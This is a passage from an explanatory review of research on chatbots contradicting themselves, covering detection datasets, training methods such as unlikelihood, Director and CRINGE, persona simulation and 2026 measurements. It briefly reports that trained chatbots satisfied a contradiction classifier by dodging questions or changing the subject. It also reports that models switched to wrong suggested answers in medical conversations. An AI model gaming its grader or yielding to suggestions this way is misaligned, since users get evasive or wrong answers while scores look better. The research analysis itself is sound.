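None of these percentages is BlenderBot's normal rate of contradiction, because the researchers had picked half of the contexts where the bot had contradicted itself. In the published version, Nie and colleagues used only such contexts, and the human-judged rate fell from 69.7% to 39.5% with sampling and from 84.2% to 55.3% with beam search. These reductions are much larger, but the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 76 contexts. For sampling, the reduction was statistically significant when three people judged each reply (*p* = 0.023) and borderline when two did (*p* = 0.051).

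### Restoring the missing context

Later researchers returned to the pairwise detector's main weakness, its lack of context. *CDConv* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a Chinese chatbot that answers "dogs, cats" when asked which animals it likes, then says it dislikes cats when asked which animals it dislikes. The contradiction is apparent only to someone who knows the first question.

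Zheng and colleagues began by reading 200 conversations between people and two Chinese chatbots, EVA and PLATO. The conversations averaged about 30 turns and contained roughly one contradiction each. In just over half of the contradictions, the bot contradicted something it had said earlier, which is the kind DECODE covers. Another 16% occurred within a single reply, such as "No, I only have a daughter" in answer to a question about having children. In a further 18%, the bot confused its role with the user's and gave a reply that would have made more sense coming from the user.

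To collect more examples of all three kinds, the researchers used software to provoke them. They asked a chatbot a question, generated a follow-up automatically, and had people label the bot's second answer. Some follow-ups reworded the first question or reversed its meaning, and others tested whether the bot could recall what the user had said. Bots were most likely to contradict the conversation when asked a question beginning "do you know...?" about something the user had just mentioned. EVA did so in 62% of its answers to these questions, and PLATO in 43%. The finished dataset has 11,660 conversations, 4,351 of which contain a contradiction.

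On this data, a RoBERTa detector that read the whole conversation was right 78.6% of the time, while one that compared only the bot's two answers was right 75.7% of the time. This reverses the ranking from DECODE's human-bot test, perhaps because these conversations were only four utterances long, and because chatbots wrote every final answer, contradictory or not, so detectors could not rely on signs that an ending had been written to order. The best system was right 80.4% of the time, using a separate classifier for each kind of contradiction and giving it only the utterances relevant to that kind. Contradictions within one reply and confused roles remained hard to detect.

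Another remedy still compares utterances in pairs but first fills in what each one leaves unsaid. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2022) at Amazon trained a model to do this in *Improving Bot Response Contradiction Detection via Utterance Rewriting*. In one example, a bot claimed to be a huge fan of Star Wars, then replied "Neither have I" when its partner mentioned never having seen a Star Wars film. The model rewrote the reply as "I have never seen a Star Wars movie", and the pairwise detector then caught the contradiction.

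Before testing this method, Jin and colleagues examined DECODE's human-bot test set and found that about a third of the dialogues without a contradiction contained only one bot utterance. A pairwise detector gets these right automatically because it has no earlier utterance to compare. Its accuracy of 84.69% therefore overstates its ability to detect contradictions, and part of its lead over the whole-dialogue detector may have the same cause. Jin and colleagues had people relabel every bot utterance in the underlying conversations, which gave 1,889 examples, 453 of them contradictions.

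On the new labels, rewriting raised precision from 73.2% to 73.5% and recall from 70.6% to 72.9%. Averaging the results from three rewriting models raised precision to 80.1%, with a recall of 71.7%. Jin and colleagues did not test an average of three detectors without rewriting, so some of this gain may come from the averaging. Simply attaching the previous human utterance to each of the bot's remarks made detection worse. Rewriting also helps with only some of the missed contradictions. Of 95 that the original detector missed, only 28 ended in an incomplete remark, and the rewriting model recovered 15 of those.

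### Contradictions written by models

DECODE was meant to detect chatbots' contradictions, but people wrote all the contradictions in its training data. Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*, tested whether this matters. They gave eight models, including ChatGPT, conversations that ended in a follow-up question. In one conversation, a speaker mentioned hurting a toe doing ballet and was then asked whether they practised often. One model, replying as that speaker, said it had never done ballet. Human annotators found 10,503 contradictory replies and 17,271 consistent ones.

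The researchers then trained one detector on DECODE and another on these replies, using the same number of examples for each. They never tested the second detector on a model whose replies it had trained on.

| Test | Trained on DECODE | Trained on models' replies |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written contradictions | 95.2% | 84.2% |
| New replies from the eight models | 54.0–65.5% | 69.0–80.0% |
| DECODE's human-bot test | 74.9% | 78.7% |

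In the second row, a detector trained on DECODE appears barely better than guessing on some models, but the way Sato and colleagues collected the replies makes it look worse than it is. To find contradictions efficiently, they generated 100 candidate replies to each question and kept the one that Nie and colleagues' detector scored as most likely to be contradictory. Even the consistent replies in the test were therefore ones that a detector trained on DECODE had scored as likelier contradictions than the other candidates. This bias is the reverse of the re-ranking problem.

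The gap was only 3.8 points on the human-bot test, which did not involve this selection. A detector trained on all of DECODE, about twice as much data, scored 82.9%, higher than the one trained on models' replies. Sato and colleagues suggest that DECODE had an advantage here because both it and the test contain conversations between people meeting for the first time.

There is more direct evidence that human-written and model-generated contradictions differ. For seven of the eight models, 8% to 24% of sampled contradictory replies also contradicted themselves, while none of 200 human-written examples did. The models' contradictions were also more ambiguous. When at least one annotator saw a contradiction in a human-written reply, the other two agreed 78.4% of the time, compared with only 30.4% for models' replies.

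Large language models can also be used to detect contradictions. In *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether several models with 7 to 13 billion parameters could tell if a dialogue contained a contradiction. Without extra training, the models' accuracy ranged from 33.6% to 64.1%. Meta's Llama 3 caught 96.1% of the contradictions, but its overall accuracy was only 49.9% because it labelled nearly every dialogue contradictory. The models that the researchers retrained on 9,659 labelled dialogues scored between 95.2% and 97.4%.

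These high scores may have the same cause as the whole-dialogue detector's 96.85% on DECODE. ChatGPT wrote the contradictory dialogues, while the others came from two existing datasets of human conversation, so a model could have learned to distinguish ChatGPT's writing from people's. Removing the contradicted turns, as Nie and colleagues did, would show how far the models relied on this difference.

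The models Wen and colleagues tested are also far weaker than 2026 models, so their scores are a poor guide to what a current model could do. More recent results, such as the accuracy of Bao and colleagues' detector, concern personas rather than contradictions in whole conversations.

A detector's flags are also less reliable for better chatbots, because those chatbots contradict themselves less often. In Sato and colleagues' data, 58% of the labelled replies from BlenderBot 2 were contradictory, compared with 3% of ChatGPT's. At a rate of 3%, if a detector correctly judged 95% of contradictions and 95% of consistent replies, only 37% of the replies it flagged would be contradictory.

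## Training models not to contradict themselves

Re-ranking can only choose among the replies a chatbot generates, so Weston and his colleagues also tried to train the chatbot to write fewer contradictions. Ordinary training is poorly suited to this because it uses only examples of what people did say. The new methods add examples of what a speaker should not say. Weston was the last author of all four papers on this work, published between 2019 and 2022.

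### Unlikelihood training

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, adapted a technique that Welleck, Weston and others had developed to stop language models repeating themselves. Ordinary training gives the model a penalty, or loss, of −log *p* for each word of a human reply, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to that word. The penalty shrinks as *p* rises. Unlikelihood training adds a second penalty for each word of a contradictory reply:

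−log(1 − *p*).

The second penalty shrinks as *p*, the probability the model gives to a word, falls. It is 2.3 when *p* is 0.9, but only 0.01 when *p* is 0.01. A constant, α, sets the weight of this penalty relative to the first.

Li and colleagues took the contradictory replies from Dialogue NLI, treating the first sentence of each pair as the message and the second as the reply. They used entailing and neutral pairs as good examples and contradictions as bad ones. They then measured the perplexity of each kind of reply and checked how often the model assigned a higher probability to a good reply than to a contradictory one.

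| Reply | Perplexity | Preferred to a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment, both sentences from one conversation | 8.5 → 9.1 | 72% → 96% |
| Entailment, sentences matched only by triple | 17.5 → 26.6 | 41% → 85% |
| Neutral | 36.7 → 39.4 | 18% → 78% |
| Contradiction | 12.5 → 248.9 | – |

Before unlikelihood training, the model ranked the neutral reply above the contradictory one in only 18% of pairs, far below the 50% expected by chance. Li and colleagues attributed this to shared words, since a contradiction often repeats most of the sentence it contradicts. The model assigned a high probability to such repetition without detecting the conflict.

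One example suggests that the trained model did more than learn to avoid certain words. The first speaker likes watching baseball and basketball but does not like running. The ordinary model gave "I love running" a perplexity of 25.5 and "I despise running" 29.9, so it rated the contradiction slightly more likely. After unlikelihood training, the figures were 226.9 and 9.4. When the first speaker did like running, the trained model's figures reversed to 3.1 and 247.1.

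The training did little harm to the model's general ability to predict conversation, raising perplexity on ordinary persona-based chat only from 11.4 to 11.9. But it had less effect on whole conversations than on isolated pairs. In whole conversations, the perplexity of contradictions rose only from 35.9 to 63.5, and about 30% of the time the contradiction still had lower perplexity than a neutral reply. Some of Dialogue NLI's labels are also wrong, so the method probably penalised some good replies.

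Nie and colleagues, who included Weston, later called this a preliminary study because it reported perplexities without measuring the replies the model generated or how often they were contradictory. A chatbot has to write its own replies rather than choose between two prepared sentences, so it can assign a low probability to "I love running" and still produce another contradiction that wasn't tested. Li and colleagues asked people to judge generated text only when they used the method against repetition and the overuse of common words.

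### Director

DECODE supplied contradictions that people had written in the context of a conversation, and two later methods used them for training. Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, added a second output to a language model. The usual output gives a probability to every word that could come next. For each of the same words, the second estimates the probability that the text is still acceptable with that word added. Director combines the two:

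*p*(word) = *p*ₗₘ(word) × *p*ₒₖ(word)^γ ÷ *Z*,

where *p*ₗₘ is the language model's probability, *p*ₒₖ is the second output's estimate, γ sets the strength of the second output, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a chatbot that has said it is a vegetarian has written "I love", and the next word is either "steak", with a probability of 0.6, or "lentils", with 0.4. If the second output rates them 0.1 and 0.9, and γ = 1, the products are 0.06 and 0.36. Once these are rescaled to add up to 1, the chance of "steak" has fallen from 60% to 14% before the word is chosen, whereas re-ranking can only be done after the reply is finished.

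Earlier systems also steered a chatbot word by word, but with a separate classifier that had to examine possible next words one at a time. Director's two outputs share a network and score the whole vocabulary at once. In the contradiction tests, Director took 0.19 seconds per reply, about the same as an unmodified chatbot, while two of the earlier systems took more than seven seconds.

DECODE labels whole replies, so Arora and colleagues applied each reply's label to every word in it. In a contradictory "I don't have any kids", even the "I" counted as a bad word. Consistent replies often start with "I" too, so over many examples the second output should learn to treat it as harmless. Each step of a training reply labels only one of the thousands of possible next words, so they added a term that pulled the estimates for all the others towards 0.5, meaning undecided. This raised the share of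 replies classed as non-contradictory from 92.1% to 94.2%.

### The CRINGE loss

Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, kept the model's design and changed only the penalty. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of a bad word without indicating what should replace it, so some of that probability can pass to another bad word. The CRINGE loss compares each bad word with a specific alternative, which it draws at random from the model's own five favourites at that point, leaving out the bad word itself. The more probable favourites are more likely to be drawn. The penalty is

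log(1 + *e*^(*s*⁻ − *s*⁺)),

where *s*⁻ is the model's score for the bad word and *s*⁺ is its score for the alternative. If the bad word leads by 2, the penalty is 2.13, and if it trails by 2, the penalty is 0.13. Training therefore moves the alternative above the bad word. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes the model is already good enough to have sensible alternatives. If its second choice is also a contradiction, the penalty promotes one contradiction over another.

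After training on the original examples, the model can also learn from its own mistakes. It writes new replies to the same conversations, a classifier labels them good or bad, and the model trains again on the original and new examples together. Adolphs and colleagues compare the classifier to the reward model in reinforcement learning. They ran two rounds of training.

The table gives their results on DECODE conversations, using a 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot. The last column shows word-overlap F1, a check on general quality that measures how many words a generated reply shares with a human reply to the same context. The researchers measured F1 on separate, ordinary conversations.

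| Method | Replies classed as non-contradictory | Word-overlap F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.3% | 18.0 |
| Re-ranking | 87.0% | 17.1 |
| Unlikelihood training | 92.3% | 18.0 |
| Director | 94.7% | 17.4 |
| CRINGE, one round | 95.3% | 18.4 |
| CRINGE, two rounds | 96.5% | 18.4 |

On these figures, every method that changed the model beat re-ranking, and CRINGE cut contradictions from about one reply in five to one in 29. The comparison with re-ranking is slightly unfair, because Adolphs and colleagues took that result from the Director paper, where the ordinary chatbot scored 77.0%.

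A bigger problem is that a classifier did all the grading, and it was trained on DECODE, like the methods it graded. The CRINGE paper does not specify whether the same classifier also labelled the replies for the second round of contradiction training, but Adolphs and colleagues did use one classifier for both jobs in a parallel experiment on toxic language. Even if they used two for contradictions, their general procedure trains the labelling classifier on the original examples, so both would have been trained on DECODE and could make many of the same mistakes. The 95.3% for one round is safer evidence than the 96.5% for two, because the first round of training used no classifier labels.

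For toxic language, Arora and colleagues also had people compare replies as an independent check, and Adolphs and colleagues repeated their test with an unrelated scoring tool. Neither paper reports human judgements of contradictions. In Nie and colleagues' re-ranking experiment, people had found far more contradictions than the detector did. A method that trains on DECODE without consulting the grading model at each reply has less opportunity to exploit that model's errors, so the gap between automatic and human counts may well be smaller here, but no one measured it.

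The published examples also show how a chatbot can satisfy the classifier without holding a better conversation. In one, a speaker on the way to Las Vegas says they can't wait to gamble, and their partner hopes they won't come home broke. The ordinary model, continuing as the traveller, contradicts itself by claiming not to gamble much. The CRINGE model praises the partner's outlook, then asks about their hobbies. In an example from the Director paper, a speaker who has just praised omelettes with bacon is asked when they last made one. Director answers, "Yes, it was delicious!", then asks what the partner does for a living and says it is a chef. Neither reply contradicts anything, but the CRINGE model changes the subject and Director doesn't answer the question. The F1 scores would not reflect this problem if it appeared mainly in the DECODE conversations, where contradictions were most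 likely.

### Taking on the other speaker's identity

People did judge the results in an earlier study, *Am I Me or You?* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2021). It examined a related fault, in which chatbots take on the identity of the person they are talking to. The study used a fantasy role-playing game that gives each speaker a character, a description of it and a setting. In one conversation the chatbot was a guest in a barn and its partner was a thief, but the chatbot said, "I am your thief! I am here to steal from you!"

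The researchers trained the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot on human conversations from the game, then had crowdworkers hold about 100 conversations with each version. The workers marked every reply that showed a mistaken identity and, separately, every reply that contained a contradiction.

| Chatbot | Mistaken identity, per reply | Mistaken identity, per conversation | Contradiction, per reply |
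|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, short context | 6.45% | 35.1% | 8.26% |
| Ordinary, long context | 7.35% | 38.4% | 7.48% |
| Unlikelihood, worst word only | 7.13% | 39.4% | 8.70% |
| Unlikelihood, all suspect words | 10.51% | 43.0% | 11.64% |
| Re-ranking | 5.56% | 34.7% | 4.83% |
| Re-attending, long context | 4.00% | 23.8% | 4.13% |
| Re-attending and re-ranking, short context | 2.23% | 14.7% | 5.33% |
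| Human | 1.34% | 5% | – |

Each chatbot wrote about eight replies per conversation, so an error in one of every 16 replies was enough to affect more than a third of conversations.

The short-context chatbot processed only the last 128 word-pieces, so its character description dropped out as a conversation went on. Extending the context to 1,024 pieces, enough to hold everything, did not reduce how often the chatbot confused its identity with its partner's. The rate rose from 6.45% to 7.35%, but the percentages imply about 800 replies per chatbot, so this small rise could be chance. The Persona-Chat models had similarly contradicted information they were given, denying that they had the pets listed in their personas.

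For unlikelihood training, Shuster and colleagues used a classifier that predicts which character is speaking. When the classifier attributed the chatbot's words to the wrong character, the training penalised either the single most misleading word or every word that led to a wrong prediction. The first version made no clear difference, and the second made mistaken identities more common. The researchers suggest that the chatbot could still go wrong in too many ways that the training did not penalise. The CRINGE loss was a later attempt to address this weakness by supplying an alternative to the penalised word.

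After the version of unlikelihood training that penalised every suspect word, people saw mistaken identities rise by more than half, but the share of replies that a classifier rated as suiting the assigned character rose slightly, from 87.6% to 88.1%. A classifier's score can therefore improve while the replies get worse. This result does not refute the 92.3% that unlikelihood training later scored on DECODE, because this test targeted mistaken identity and used the model's own replies as bad examples.

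The most successful change was to the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the text influences the next word. At each word, BlenderBot normally attends to the reply so far and then to the whole context. Shuster and colleagues added a step in which it attended again to selected information, such as its character's name and description and its partner's name. This step reused existing parameters, so the model did not grow. With the long context, it reduced contradictions from 7.48% to 4.13% of replies, and crowdworkers rated the chatbot more engaging (4.34 out of 5, compared with 4.16).

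Re-ranking reduced mistaken identities in the short-context version of this chatbot to 2.23% of replies, about a third of the original rate. That is fairly close to the human rate of 1.34%, but measured per conversation, the chatbot still made the mistake nearly three times as often as people did.

### Training simulated people

More recent work has returned to training, with large language models in place of the classifiers. Researchers increasingly use these models to simulate people, for example as patients in practice conversations with a therapy chatbot. A simulated patient with depression may become cheerful after a few kind words, which makes it a poor test. Abdulhai and colleagues at Berkeley, the University of Washington and Google DeepMind tried to correct this in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*.

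They gave a language model one of three roles: a partner in casual conversation, a student with a preferred way of learning, or a patient. A second model played the other speaker, and a third, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, judged consistency in three ways:

- *Prompt-to-line* consistency is the share of the simulated person's lines that fit the persona.
- *Line-to-line* consistency is the share that conflict with none of that person's earlier lines. This is essentially the pairwise test from DECODE.
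- *Question-and-answer* consistency is the share of questions about the persona, such as whether the patient enjoys crowds, that get the same answer from the conversation as from the persona.

Before training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.62 for prompt-to-line consistency in casual conversation, 0.82 as a student and 0.66 as a patient. Its line-to-line consistency was 0.99 in casual conversation but only 0.68 as a patient, where the judge found that nearly a third of its lines conflicted with an earlier one. Abdulhai and colleagues nevertheless describe line-to-line consistency as uniformly high.

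The researchers then trained this model by reinforcement learning, using the prompt-to-line judgement of each line as the reward. The model saw the whole preceding conversation when writing each line. Prompt-to-line consistency rose by 58.5% in casual conversation, 20.6% for students and 37.6% for patients. These must be relative gains, since a score of 0.62 cannot rise by 58.5 points. The method also beat imitation of good examples and a technique that learned from a fixed set of labelled replies.

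The same kind of judge supplied the rewards and measured the improvement, which raises the same problem as using a detector to evaluate responses it selected. Abdulhai and colleagues also had people rate conversations from the trained models, and report that the ratings supported the result, but the sample was only ten conversations. In casual conversation, the judge agreed with people on 94% of line-to-line judgements, but on only 75% of prompt-to-line and 50% of question-and-answer judgements. Rewarding a model for sticking to a persona can also penalise legitimate change. As the researchers acknowledge, real people change their minds, and a real patient may gradually improve.

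*PICon* later tested a model from this project in a much harder setting. Its automated interviewer asked ten questions about a character's life, asked 40 more that built on the answers, and then repeated the first ten. The researchers interviewed eight groups of simulated people and 63 real ones. They scored each on contradictions and evasions, on whether checkable claims were true, and on whether the repeated questions got the same answers. No simulated group matched the real people overall, and the two groups that used specially trained models, including Abdulhai and colleagues' model, came last.

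This suggests that a small model trained to fit its persona may still do worse under questioning than a stronger one that is simply given a description. It does not show that the training failed, because five of the other groups ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a far more capable model than an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and the overall score covered factual accuracy as well as self-contradiction.

### Measurements from 2026

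Recent studies of stronger models mostly measure faults that resemble self-contradiction, and none of those described here reports how often models contradict themselves in ordinary conversation. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They started each conversation with a lasting instruction, such as to play a role or always answer in three bullet points. After up to 12 turns, they checked whether the model could answer a new question while still following the instruction. The success rate ranged from 62.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, with four of the seven models above 95%. The average for role and persona instructions was 89.7%.

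Zhu and Yuan also asked the models, in a separate copy of each conversation, to repeat the instruction. In 88.6% of the failures they found, the model could still state the rule it had just broken. Shuster and colleagues' long-context chatbot had likewise failed to use the character description in its context, so models still have difficulty applying available information, as they did in 2021. *Stable Personas* (2026) reports that seven models described their assigned personalities consistently when asked, but that those with moderate or strong traits displayed them less as conversations went on.

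Direct contradictions still occur within single answers. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) lists them among eight common faults in cases where a model solved a problem posed on its own but failed it in a conversation. Some models stated one answer, then reached a different one in their explanation, usually without acknowledging the conflict.

A speaker who learns something new should revise what they said earlier. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models change their answers for good reasons. They gave 17 models medical questions and introduced the possible answers one after another. Models that had at first declined to choose an answer switched to wrong suggestions nearly as often as to right ones, at rates of up to 50%.
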